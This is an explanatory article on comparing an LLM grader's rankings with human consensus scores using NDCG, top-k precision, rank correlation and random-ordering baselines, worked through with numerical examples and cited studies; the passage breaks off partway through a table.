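# Comparing an LLM Grader with Human Consensus Using NDCG and Top-k Precision

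## What is being compared, and how the two measures are computed

An LLM grader is a large language model (LLM) that scores each item in a set for relevance or quality. The items may be news articles, conference papers, grant applications or search results. Organizations want models to do this work because human rating is slow and expensive, but human ratings are still the standard for judging the models. Researchers typically collect several people's ratings of the same items, combine them into one score per item (the human consensus), and check how closely the model's scores follow it.

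Two measures are common in these checks. To compute normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a researcher takes the items in the model's order, adds up their human scores with more weight given to earlier positions, and divides the total by the largest total any order could give. The simpler measure, precision at k, is the share of the model's first k items that belong in the top k, by whatever definition the study uses.

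Mel and Noir (2025) used both measures in *Public Service Algorithm*. Working at the European Broadcasting Union, they had editors from public broadcasters and eight language models rate the same 30 news articles on four criteria, including depth of analysis. They then compared each model's top five articles with the editors' top five. The two measures did not always rank the models in the same order. Command R+ picked two of the editors' top five and LLaMA 3 70B picked three, but Command R+ had a slightly higher NDCG. The arithmetic below shows how this can happen.

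### From ratings to a ranking

The simplest kind of grader reads one item and returns one number. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) tested such a grader on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The prompt listed criteria such as novelty and soundness, and the model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning before giving a score from 1 to 10. In other versions, the model also saw three similar papers with their known scores, or scored five papers together.

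Huang and Zhou also tried two methods in which the model picks the better of two papers instead of scoring each one. A formula then turns many such choices into a rating for each paper. Under the Elo formula, which comes from chess, the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down, and the change is larger when the result is less expected. With Huang and Zhou's settings, a win over an equally rated paper raises a paper's rating by 16 points. Their other method, a Swiss tournament, pairs papers with similar records over several rounds and rates each paper by its wins, ties and losses. Every method produces one number per paper, which is all that NDCG and precision require.

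A model may give the same item different scores on different runs, so some researchers average several. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) averaged up to ten scores per application, varying the wording of the prompt each time. The paper argues that repetition reveals how sure the model is. If the model gives a proposal a 4 four times and a 5 once, the average of 4.2 suggests that the proposal is slightly better than one that gets a 4 every time.

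Human ratings need combining too, and how they are combined can affect the result. If five people rate an article 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5, the mean is 2.6, the median is 2, and the most common rating is 1. The mean is the usual choice. Huang and Zhou also recomputed their results with the median and the most common rating, and their five methods ranked in the same order each time, at least when compared by rank correlation.

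Some studies need whole-number labels. In *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) had four experts label legal documents as irrelevant (0), partially relevant (1) or relevant (2). They averaged the labels and then rounded, because standard evaluation software generally expects integers. They rounded halves to the nearest even number, so a document with two 0s and two 1s (mean 0.5) gets a 0, and one with two 1s and two 2s (mean 1.5) gets a 2. Majority vote avoids fractions but needs a rule for ties. *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (2026) describes a vote among five graders in which ties go to the lower grade. Those graders are models, but the same rule would work for people.

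A consensus score is an estimate. In Mel and Noir's study, the editors completed only 68.9% of the ratings, and some were much stricter than others, so an article's average depends partly on who rated it.

Sorting the items from highest score to lowest gives a ranking, but tied scores leave part of the order undecided. If a grader scores 30 articles with whole numbers from 0 to 5, at least five of them must share a score, and their order then depends on something other than the grader's judgment, such as the alphabet or the order of rows in a file. Averages of many ratings tie less often, although rounding them creates more ties.

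NDCG uses the values of the human scores but only the order of the grader's scores. Two graders that put the items in the same order therefore get the same NDCG, as Wang, Wang and colleagues note in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013). Scoring every paper two points too high doesn't lower a grader's NDCG.

### DCG, the ideal DCG and NDCG

NDCG comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Järvelin and Kekäläinen proposed it in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (2002) because the usual tests gave a system as much credit for a marginally relevant document as for an excellent one.

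The calculation starts with the gain, the value that an item adds to the total. Write g₁ for the gain of the item that the grader ranks first, g₂ for the second, and so on. The discounted cumulative gain of the first k items is

DCG@k = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + … + gₖ/log₂(k + 1)

The logarithms discount the gain of lower-ranked items. An item in first place keeps its full gain, since log₂(2) is 1, while items in second through fifth place keep 63%, 50%, 43% and 39%. Items below position k are not counted. Järvelin and Kekäläinen used a discount because a user is less likely to look at a document the further down it sits. They chose a logarithm because dividing by the position itself seemed too steep a discount for users willing to keep reading.

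DCG alone is hard to interpret, because its size depends on the scale and on how many good items there are. The ideal DCG supplies a maximum. It is the same sum with the items sorted by their human consensus scores, best first, and the final measure is the ratio:

NDCG@k = DCG@k / ideal DCG@k

There are two common ways to turn a human score into a gain. One uses the raw score, so a 4 gives a gain of 4. The other uses 2 to the power of the score, minus 1, so a 4 gives 15 and a 5 gives 31. In the exponential version, each extra point roughly doubles the gain, so mistakes about the best items lower NDCG more. When the only scores are 0 and 1, the two versions are identical. Mel and Noir use the raw score, as do Huang and Zhou.

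A small example shows the difference. Three people rate three items, and a grader scores the same items on a scale of its own.

| Item | Human ratings | Consensus (mean) | Exponential gain | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| B | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| C | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The human order is A, B, C. The grader's order is B, A, C, so it has swapped the top two. With raw-score gains:

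- DCG@3 = 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.631 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.02
- Ideal DCG@3 = 4 × 1 + 3 × 0.631 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.39
- NDCG@3 = 6.02 / 6.39 = 0.94

With exponential gains, the same swap gives an NDCG of 16.96 / 19.92, or 0.85. Both values are equally correct, but readers cannot compare a study's NDCG with those of other studies without knowing which gain function it used.

The starting point of the scale also affects NDCG. Adding one point to every human score in the example, as if the raters had used a scale from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, raises the raw-score NDCG from 0.94 to 0.96, even though the raters' opinions have not changed. NDCG@k reaches 0 only when all of the grader's first k items have a gain of zero, so even a bad ranking can score well above 0. A grader that completely reversed the original list, to C, B, A, would score 0.77 with raw-score gains.

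The base of the logarithm makes no difference in the modern formula, because changing it multiplies the DCG and the ideal DCG by the same constant, which then cancels. The base did matter in the original version, where Järvelin and Kekäläinen divided by the logarithm of the position itself, not of the position plus one, and applied no discount at positions smaller than the base. With base 2, the first two positions both carry full weight, so the grader in the example would score a perfect 1 at k = 3 despite its swap. With base 10, the first ten positions would all count equally.

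It is easy to choose the wrong items for the ideal list. Järvelin and Kekäläinen built theirs from all the known relevant documents for a query, whether or not the system had found them. Suppose a second grader ranks the three items B, C, A. Its DCG@2 is 3.63. The best two items overall, A and B, give an ideal of 5.89, so NDCG@2 is 0.62. If the ideal list contained only the two items the grader picked, NDCG@2 would be 1, a perfect score, even though the grader left out the best item. Mel and Noir write that they sorted "the same articles" by human score, which could mean all 30 articles or only a model's five. A study that reports NDCG@k should state which items its ideal list was drawn from.

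### Precision at five, in two forms

Researchers use "precision at five" for two different calculations. One is top-five overlap, the number of items that appear in both the grader's top five and the human top five, divided by five. Mel and Noir use this version. Order within the five does not affect the score. The swap in the earlier example would not lower it, because the grader's top two and the human top two contain the same items.

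With five places, the overlap can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Mel and Noir report an impossible 0.75 for their two best models, Qwen 72B and Mistral Nemo. Their table of selections shows that each model picked four of the editors' five articles, so the figure should be 0.8.

Thresholded precision at five is the share of the grader's top five items whose human consensus score passes a cut set by the researcher, whether or not those items are in the human top five. Huang and Zhou set the cut at a mean reviewer score of 6 and looked at each method's first 20 papers. About 92 of their 232 papers pass, so a grader could fill its 20 places from any of those 92 and score 1, whereas top-20 overlap would accept only 20 of them. If only three items pass, even a perfect grader cannot exceed 0.6 for precision at five. Thresholded precision therefore depends heavily on where the cut falls, while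 with overlap, a tiny gap in human scores between fifth and sixth place can decide whether a choice is right or wrong.

Some studies report recall as well. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formulas. If R is the set of items that the grader picks and G is the set of correct items, then

precision = (number of items in both R and G) / (number of items in R)

recall = (number of items in both R and G) / (number of items in G)

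Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of articles the grader's and editors' lists share. When each list has five articles, the denominators are also the same, so precision and recall are equal. If the grader finds four of the editors' five articles, both are 4/5. Reporting recall alongside top-five overlap therefore adds no information, unless a tie for fifth place lets a sixth article into the editors' list. The two can differ when the editors' list includes every article that passes a threshold. If 12 articles pass and the grader's top five contains four of them, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.33.

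### Rank correlation and kappa

Three other statistics often appear alongside these measures. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the items' positions in the two rankings. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters' labels agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label.

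Rho and tau range from −1 to 1 and give the bottom of the list as much weight as the top. Kappa is computed from labels, so it can detect problems that the ranking measures miss, such as a grader that orders papers well but accepts nearly all of them. Fernandes and colleagues follow a common convention under which a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial.

### Two uses of the same measures

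So far, the grader has ranked the items and the human scores have supplied the gains, so a high NDCG means that the grader puts items people rated highly near the top. Mel and Noir's study and Huang and Zhou's both use this design. Thelwall and colleagues also test the grader's own ordering, but only with Spearman's rho.

Search researchers more often substitute the grader for the human judge. Fernandes and colleagues tested whether a model could replace the experts who label the documents used to compare search systems. Each of their 15 systems returned a ranked list of documents for each of 46 queries. The researchers used the human labels to compute NDCG for the first ten documents in each list, then averaged over the queries to get one score per system. They ranked the systems by these scores, repeated the calculation with the grader's labels, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's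 tau and Spearman's rho.

In this design, NDCG instead measures how well each search system performs. The best of the 15 systems scored 0.39 with the human labels. The test of the grader is whether its labels rank the systems in the same order as the human labels do. A grader can do well on this test even if it mislabels many individual documents, provided its mistakes affect all the systems about equally. Comparisons of graders on web-search collections use the same design.

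*RAGEAR* (Granata, Lamazzi and colleagues, 2026) combined the two designs in a study of university course recommendations. It first checked a grader's relevance scores against people's on a sample of 20 queries, then used the grader's scores on 152 queries to compare three recommender systems. NDCG used the full 0-to-5 scores, while precision counted a course as relevant if it scored at least 3.

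| Study | What the grader's scores do | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mel and Noir | Rank 30 news articles | NDCG@5 and top-five overlap with editors |
| Huang and Zhou | Rank 232 conference papers | NDCG, thresholded precision at 20, rank correlation and kappa |
| Thelwall and colleagues | Rank 2,267 grant applications within four funding calls | Spearman's rho with experts' average scores |
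| Fernandes and colleagues | Label documents in order to rank 15 search systems | Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho between system rankings |
| Granata and colleagues | Label courses, first as a check against people, then to rank three recommenders | Agreement with people, then NDCG and precision for each recommender |

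## Ten items ranked by three graders: where the measures part

A constructed example shows how far NDCG and top-k overlap can disagree. Suppose several editors rate ten articles, a to j, from 0 to 5, and their mean ratings are as follows.

| Article | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

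Articles a and b are clearly the best. The next four have nearly equal scores, and e in fifth place is only 0.1 ahead of f in sixth. The rest are weak, and j is close to worthless. No two articles tie, which makes the example tidier than most real data.

Three LLM graders then rank the same articles. Grader A's top five is e, d, c, b, a, which has the same five articles as the human consensus but in reverse order. Grader B's is a, b, c, d, f, which matches the consensus except that f replaces e in fifth place. Grader C's is j, a, b, c, d.

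All five of A's articles are in the editors' top five, so A scores 5/5, or 1.0. B includes f instead of e, and C includes j instead of e, so each scores 4/5, or 0.8.

### Raw-score gains, step by step

The table shows each article's gain (its human mean) times the discount for the position that the grader gives it. The "ideal" column uses the editors' own order. (Some columns differ from their totals in the last digit because of rounding.)

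| Position | Discount | Ideal | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | a: 4.600 | e: 2.800 | a: 4.600 | j: 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.631 | b: 2.776 | d: 1.830 | b: 2.776 | a: 2.902 |
| 3 | 0.500 | c: 1.500 | c: 1.500 | c: 1.500 | b: 2.200 |
| 4 | 0.431 | d: 1.249 | b: 1.895 | d: 1.249 | c: 1.292 |
| 5 | 0.387 | e: 1.083 | a: 1.780 | f: 1.045 | d: 1.122 |
| DCG@5 | | 11.208 | 9.804 | 11.170 | 7.716 |
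| NDCG@5 | | 1 | 0.875 | 0.997 | 0.688 |
| Top-five overlap | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Grader A scores highest on overlap, but B scores highest on NDCG. C ties with B on overlap but scores far below it on NDCG.

B's mistake barely lowers its NDCG because f is nearly as good as e. Their gains differ by 0.1, which the fifth-place discount reduces to 0.04 out of 11.2. The same mistake lowers B's overlap score by a fifth because f falls just outside the editors' top five.

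A's reversal doesn't lower its overlap score, but it lowers its NDCG by 0.125, to 0.875. A loses 2.75 points of DCG in the first two places, where it has e and d instead of a and b, but regains 1.34 in the last two, where a and b appear. NDCG stays this high for a backwards list because all five articles are reasonably good and even the fifth place keeps 39% of its gain.

C includes j instead of e and ranks j first, which pushes every good article down one place. If C had put j last, its NDCG would be 0.910. Including the wrong article therefore lowers NDCG by 0.09, and putting it first lowers it by another 0.22.

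### Steeper gains make the reversal expensive

With exponential gains (2 to the power of the score, minus 1), article a is worth 23.25 and article e is worth 5.96. Article a therefore counts for nearly four times as much as e, compared with 1.6 times as much with raw scores.

| Position | Ideal | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a: 23.25 | e: 5.96 | a: 23.25 | j: 0.15 |
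| 2 | b: 12.69 | d: 4.08 | b: 12.69 | a: 14.67 |
| 3 | c: 3.50 | c: 3.50 | c: 3.50 | b: 10.06 |
| 4 | d: 2.78 | b: 8.66 | d: 2.78 | c: 3.01 |
| 5 | e: 2.31 | a: 8.99 | f: 2.13 | d: 2.50 |
| DCG@5 | 44.53 | 31.20 | 44.35 | 30.39 |
| NDCG@5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.996 | 0.68 |

B's and C's scores hardly change, but A's drops from 0.875 to 0.70. The penalty for the reversal has more than doubled, although neither A's list nor the editors' opinions have changed. A's lead over C has shrunk from 0.19 to 0.02.

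Even steeper gains reverse the order of A and C. If each extra point triples the value of an article instead of doubling it (3 to the power of the score, minus 1), A scores 0.61 and C scores 0.68. The two excellent articles, a and b, now account for most of the total. C ranks them second and third, while A ranks them fifth and fourth, and this difference outweighs the useless article at the top of C's ranking.

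The choice of gains can change which ranking wins whenever there are more than two grades of quality, as Zhou, Zha and colleagues (2012) proved in *Learning the Gain Values and Discount Factors of DCG*. With only two grades, the winner is always the ranking whose good items have the larger total discount, however much a good item is worth, because the discounts for the first k positions add up to the same total in every ranking. With three or more grades, two sets of gains that put the grades in the same order always give the same perfect ranking the top score, but they can reverse the order of two imperfect rankings. A researcher's choice of gains may therefore determine which of two imperfect graders scores higher.

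Not every evaluation uses raw scores as gains. *SAGE* (2026) describes the evaluation of a search system in commercial use, with exponential gains and k set to the number of documents users are likely to see. In *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, Moffat (2022) gives an example with four grades worth 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, so the biggest step is between the second and third grades.

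One way to choose is to ask the editors who will use the rankings whether they would rather receive A's list or C's. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating both gains and discounts from many such choices. In their simulations, about 200 choices were enough to predict nearly 95% of new ones, but a formula generated the choices, not people. Sirotkin's *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2012) uses people's choices to test the measures themselves, by counting how often a measure gives the higher score to the list that users prefer. His study was small, and he presents it mainly as a demonstration of the method.

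### What the discount assumes about the reader

The discount, too, is an assumption about how people use a list. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023) spell it out in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*. They show that DCG can estimate the total value that users get from a list of recommendations if several conditions hold. Three of them matter most here:

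- The chance that a user looks at an item depends only on its position.
- An item that the user does not look at has no value.
- The value of an item does not depend on which other items are in the list.

Under these conditions, the expected value of an item is its quality times the chance that someone looks at it, and the value of the list is the sum of its items' expected values. The discount is the chance of looking, so the standard discounts correspond to an audience in which everyone reads the first article, 63% read the second, and 39% read the fifth.

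The same numbers also give the chance that a reader continues to the next article. *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics* (2023) describes a framework that interprets ranking measures this way. In the example, 63% of readers go on from the first article to the second, 79% of those go on to the third, 86% of those to the fourth, and 90% of those to the fifth. NDCG@5 then assumes that everyone stops, which is odd because readers had become more likely to continue with each article. Rank-biased precision, another measure in the framework, instead assumes the same chance of continuing after every article.

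Changing the reader changes the results. The next table keeps the raw-score gains and replaces only the discounts.

| Reader | Weights for positions 1 to 5 | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the first article | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.609 | 1.000 | 0.043 |
| Has a 50% chance of continuing after each article | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 | 0.722 | 0.999 | 0.514 |
| Standard NDCG@5 | 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431, 0.387 | 0.875 | 0.997 | 0.688 |
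| Reads all five | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.853 |

The last row applies when an editor will read all five articles before choosing one, or when a funder will support all five of the top applications. The order within the five doesn't affect the outcome, so A is the best grader, and NDCG@5 wrongly lowers its score for ordering. Overlap is more accurate here, but it still gives B and C the same score. Adding up the human scores without a discount is better, because it shows that f is a fine substitute for e and that j is a bad one.

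The discount can also fail when the reader is a language model, which many systems now use to write answers from search results. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, moved one relevant passage through a list of irrelevant ones and had a small model, Qwen 7B, answer 500 questions. It did best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or the end, and worst when it was in the middle. NDCG falls steadily as the passage moves down, so it is lowest when the passage is last. Precision is the same at every position, which is also wrong, but less misleading about the last one.

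The third condition fails when items overlap in content. If items a and b report the same press conference, a reader gains little from b after reading a, but b still contributes its full human score to DCG. Neither NDCG nor top-five overlap adjusts for this.

### What each measure leaves out

Suppose grader B scores article a at 5.0 and gives each following article 0.1 less, in the order a, b, c, d, f, e, g, h, i, j. The worst article, j, gets 4.1. B's average score is 4.55 and the editors' is 2.36, so B is more than two points too generous on average. B's scores for a and j also differ by only 0.9 points, while the editors' differ by 4.4. B's NDCG@5 is still 0.997 and its overlap is still 0.8, because its order has not changed.

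Inflation doesn't matter if the grader is only choosing the best five articles of the day, but it does if articles must reach a minimum score. With a cutoff of 4, B would accept all ten articles, while only a and b would pass on the editors' scores. This matters for Mel and Noir, who want editors to use a model's ratings of incoming articles as a threshold. A high NDCG@5 would not show that such a threshold works, so they would need to compare the scores directly, for example by checking the average difference between the model's scores and the editors'.

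Both measures also ignore the order below position k. Suppose B keeps its top five but reverses the rest, so its sixth to tenth places go to j, i, h, g, e. NDCG@5 and top-five overlap do not change, but Spearman's rho, which covers the whole list, falls from 0.99 to 0.70. NDCG over all ten positions falls only from just under 1.000 to 0.984, because the articles at the bottom have small gains and the discounts there are almost the same. A rank correlation is a better choice for a researcher who cares about the whole order.

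Overlap also doesn't measure how bad a wrong choice is. If C had put f at the top instead of j, its overlap would still be 0.8, while its NDCG@5 would rise from 0.688 to 0.911.

The lowest gain in common use is zero, so NDCG gives a harmful item the same gain as a useless one. If j turned out to be a fabricated story and the editors gave it a 0, C's NDCG@5 would fall only from 0.688 to 0.671. Trappolini and colleagues found that the difference between harmful and useless items can matter for systems that answer questions. They gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, and accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the irrelevant passages were misleading than when they were easy to dismiss. NDCG would give the two lists the same score.

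*SAGE* addresses the problem by reporting NDCG alongside a "poor match rate", the share of the top k items with a relevance score of 1 or lower. With the editors' means as the relevance scores, the rate in the example is 0 for A and B and 0.2 for C, which would alert an editor to j.

Overlap also differs from NDCG in being symmetric. Swapping the roles of the grader and the editors doesn't change how many articles their lists share, but it can change NDCG a great deal, because only the editors' scores supply the gains. Rank-biased overlap, which some of the studies described later use, is also symmetric but gives early positions more weight.

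Grader C shows how much. Suppose that C gives j a 5.0 and that its scores fall by 0.2 per article through a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h and i, which gets a 3.2. Measured against the editors' scores, C's ranking has an NDCG@5 of 0.688. Now treat C's scores as the gains and test the editors' ranking against them:

- DCG@5 of the editors' order = 4.8 × 1 + 4.6 × 0.631 + 4.4 × 0.5 + 4.2 × 0.431 + 4.0 × 0.387 = 13.26
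- Ideal DCG@5 = 5.0 × 1 + 4.8 × 0.631 + 4.6 × 0.5 + 4.4 × 0.431 + 4.2 × 0.387 = 13.85
- NDCG@5 = 13.26 / 13.85 = 0.96

The two rankings have not changed, but on C's compressed scale no mistake lowers NDCG much. NDCG is a sensible measure of agreement only if the human scores are a suitable standard. It would be a poor way to compare two editors, since the result would depend on whose scores were used as the gains.

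### Do equal differences mean equal improvements?

With raw-score gains, B's NDCG is 0.12 higher than A's, and A's is 0.19 higher than C's. Information retrieval researchers disagree about whether NDCG can support claims such as that the improvement from C to A is about one and a half times as large as the improvement from A to B. They even disagree about whether it makes sense to average NDCG scores.

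*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) argues that averages are meaningful only for scores on an interval scale. On an ordinal scale, such as a ranking of wines from dry to sweet, only the order of the values has meaning. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences also mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. Stretching some parts of an ordinal scale and shrinking others is legitimate as long as the order stays the same, but it can reverse which of two averages is higher.

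According to Ferrante and colleagues, the possible values of an interval scale must be equally spaced, and those of DCG and NDCG are not. Moffat gives an example in which items are either relevant or not, with at least three of each. NDCG@3 then has eight possible values: 0, 0.235, 0.296, 0.469, 0.531, 0.704, 0.765 and 1. The gaps between neighboring values range from about 0.06 to 0.235.

Ferrante and colleagues show what can go wrong with a simpler measure, reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item. Suppose one search system puts that item first for one query and fourth for another. Its average reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.625. A second system puts it second both times and averages 0.5, so the first system scores better. But the second system has the better average position, 2 compared with 2.5.

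Their solution is to list every value a measure can take, sort the values, and replace each one with its place in the list. The eight NDCG@3 values would become 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Applying this to several measures on standard search collections changed, on average, about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly. The choice therefore affects the conclusions, but this result does not show which set of decisions was right.

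Moffat thinks averaging the original scores is legitimate, and he compares them to salaries. Academic ranks are only ordinal, and at his imaginary university the four ranks earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The steps are unequal, but nobody objects to calculating the average salary, because the dollars are real. He argues that a measure can likewise assign unequally spaced values to rankings if the values reflect how useful the rankings are to people. He also objects that the proposed solution, applied to reciprocal rank, would make a drop from 1st to 2nd place as serious as a drop from 99th to 100th, when few users would consider those drops equal.

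Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) answered him in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*. They insist that an interval scale must, by formal definition, have equal spacing, and that a good reason for choosing certain numbers does not make those numbers an interval scale. They add that their conversion keeps the order in which a measure ranks the possible lists, and that they never meant it to make the measure describe usefulness better.

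Part of this dispute is about what "interval scale" means. Moffat's condition is more useful for someone testing a grader, because equal spacing between scores does not guarantee equal differences in value. Top-five overlap has equally spaced values (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on), and Ferrante and colleagues accept precision as an interval scale when all the lists have the same length. But replacing e with f and replacing e with j both lower the score by 0.2, and an editor would not consider those mistakes equally bad.

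Moffat's condition is also hard to meet. The gap between A and C is 0.19 with raw gains and 0.02 with exponential gains, and it changes sign with steeper ones. At most one of these gaps can match the difference in what the lists are worth to editors, and the formula doesn't show which. The human ratings have the same problem even before anyone calculates NDCG. Moffat points out that a patient whose pain goes from eight to four on a ten-point scale has less pain, but not necessarily half as much. Likewise, an editor's 4 may be worth more or less than twice a 2, but a raw-score gain treats it as worth exactly twice as much.

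Averaging over several lists creates another problem, because NDCG divides each list's DCG by the maximum possible for that list. Suppose graders A and B also rank the next day's ten articles, and only one is decent, with a human mean of 2.0, while the others have 0. A puts the decent article first and B puts it third.

| | Grader A: DCG@5 | Grader A: NDCG@5 | Grader B: DCG@5 | Grader B: NDCG@5 |
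|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 9.80 | 0.875 | 11.17 | 0.997 |
| Second day | 2.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Average | 5.90 | 0.94 | 6.08 | 0.75 |

B has the higher average DCG, but A has the higher average NDCG. Jeunen and colleagues prove that normalising DCG can reverse an order in this way. On a large recommendation platform, they found that DCG closely followed the value users got over time, while NDCG did not. When two versions of the system were compared directly, both measures usually favoured the better version, but DCG was better at detecting real improvements.

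Normalising gives every day the same importance, which is reasonable if the broadcaster has to publish something even when the news is poor. DCG gives more importance to days with many good articles. Moffat notes that normalising implies that users value a good item more when good items are scarce, and that users somehow know how scarce those items are. Ferrante and colleagues say that averaging across such lists mixes different scales, like averaging the weights of objects on planets with different gravity.

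A researcher who doesn't want to take a side can count the lists on which each grader does better. The sign test, a standard significance test, needs only these counts, and Ferrante and colleagues accept it for ordinal scales. Dividing by the ideal DCG cannot change the winner on any single list, so DCG and NDCG give the same count. Here each grader wins one day. The count still depends on the choice of gains and discounts, and it ignores the size of each win, so a grader slightly better on most days would beat one far better on a few.

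## The score a random ordering earns

In the ten-article example, Grader C ranks a nearly worthless article first and still has an NDCG@5 of 0.688. Shuffling the same ten articles at random would give an average of 0.62, and a reader needs this baseline to see that C's score is poor.

### Deriving the chance level

In a random ordering, every article is equally likely to land in every position. The expected gain at any position is therefore the mean gain of all the articles. Adding up the positions, each with its own discount, gives

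expected DCG@k = mean gain × sum of the first k discounts

The ideal DCG depends only on the human scores, so it is the same for every ordering. Dividing by it gives the chance level:

expected NDCG@k = (mean gain × sum of the first k discounts) / ideal DCG@k

The editors' scores for the ten articles add up to 23.6, so with raw-score gains the mean gain is 2.36.

- At k = 5, the discounts add up to 2.948 and the ideal DCG is 11.21, so the chance level is 2.36 × 2.948 / 11.21 = 0.62.
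- At k = 10, the discounts add up to 4.544 and the ideal DCG is 13.19, so the chance level is 2.36 × 4.544 / 13.19 = 0.81.

The worst possible ordering, a complete reversal of the editors' order, still earns an NDCG@10 of 0.63 over the whole list, so every grader scores between 0.63 and 1. NDCG@5 is harsher because it stops at the first five places, which in the reversed list hold only the weaker articles.

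The chance level of top-five overlap is easier to calculate. When ten items are ordered at random, each of the top five places has a 5 in 10 chance of holding one of the editors' top five, so the expected overlap is 0.5. In general, the expected overlap is k divided by the number of items. For thresholded precision, the chance level is the share of all items that meet the threshold.

| Measure on the ten articles | Average of random orderings | Worst ordering |
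|---|---|---|
| NDCG@5 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| NDCG@10 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Top-five overlap | 0.50 | 0 |
| Spearman's rho | 0 | −1 |

These are averages, and a single random ordering can score well above or below them. The standard deviation of NDCG@5 over all orderings of the ten articles is 0.14, so C's score is only about half a standard deviation above the average, and roughly a third of random orderings would beat it. High overlap can also happen by chance on so short a list. There are 252 ways to choose five articles from ten, and 26 of them include at least four of the editors' five, so a random grader has a 10% chance of scoring 0.8 or better.

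A random ordering is much less likely to score well in Mel and Noir's study, where the models chose five articles from 30. The expected overlap is 5/30, or 0.17. About 18% of random orderings would match at least two of the editors' five articles, as Command R+ did, and about 2% would match at least three. Fewer than one in 1,000 would match four, as the two best models did. Four matches are therefore strong evidence that a model shares some of the editors' judgment, but two are very weak evidence.

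### What raises and lowers the floor

The expected NDCG of a random ordering equals the mean gain of all the items divided by the discount-weighted average gain of the best k items. This score is therefore high whenever the best k items are not much better than the rest.

The chance level rises with the cutoff k, because the best k items then include weaker ones. For the ten articles, it is 0.51 at k = 1, 0.57 at k = 3, 0.62 at k = 5 and 0.81 at k = 10. Two studies that report NDCG at different cutoffs therefore have different chance levels, even if they use the same items.

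The spread of the human scores matters even more. If the editors like everything and their scores run from 4.6 down to 3.7 in steps of 0.1, a random ordering averages an NDCG@5 of 0.93. If one article gets a 5 and the other nine get 0, it averages 0.29. Exponential gains widen the differences between good and middling items, so they lower the random ordering's average, from 0.62 to 0.47 for the original ten articles.

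How a longer list changes the chance level of NDCG depends on the added items' scores. Adding ten articles with scores of 0 halves the mean gain, so the chance level at k = 5 falls from 0.62 to 0.31. Adding ten articles with the same scores as the first ten leaves the mean gain unchanged, but the chance level still falls to 0.55 because the ideal top five now has two articles at 4.6 and two at 4.4. The chance level of top-five overlap is 0.25 in both cases because it depends only on k and the number of items. Readers can calculate it for any study that reports those two numbers. For NDCG they also need the human scores, so researchers who don't publish the scores should publish the chance level.

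A random ordering can earn a very high NDCG. Harris, Levene and colleagues (2016), in *The Anatomy of a Search and Mining System for Digital Archives*, had 24 people grade the top ten results for 50 searches of the King James Bible. The grades ran from 1 (not relevant) to 4, and the researchers combined them into a consensus. On the 40 searches whose results appeared in shuffled order, the system's own ranking had an NDCG@10 of 0.983, which looks almost perfect. But the shuffled order that the users saw scored 0.894 against their grades. When the researchers simulated 1,000 users who assigned grades at random, the average NDCG@10 was 0.870.

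Several choices in that study raise the score a random ordering earns. The cutoff covers all ten results, the search engine had already filtered out most irrelevant passages, and even a "not relevant" result earns a gain of 1. Harris and colleagues also used the original version of the discount, which gives the first two positions full weight. Their system clearly beat chance, but a reader who saw only its score of 0.983 would not know that a random ranking could be improved on by only 0.13.

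### Why NDCG tends to 1 on very long lists

Wang and colleagues proved that NDCG computed over the whole list with the logarithmic discount converges to 1 for every ranking function as the list grows, including random rankings and even rankings that put the best items last. The theorem assumes that the items are independent draws from one fixed population, so the share of good items stays about the same as the list gets longer.

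This happens because the logarithm flattens out. In a list of a million items, the discount is 0.053 at position 500,000 and 0.050 at position 1,000,000. Nearly all the positions have almost the same weight, so it hardly matters which of them the good items occupy. The proof takes the worst case, in which every good item comes after every bad one, and shows that its DCG divided by the ideal DCG still tends to 1. Every other ordering scores between the worst case and 1, so its score also tends to 1.

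The convergence is slow. The next table applies the formulas to lists in which half the items are good (gain 1) and half are worthless (gain 0), with no cutoff.

| Number of items | Worst ordering | Average of random orderings |
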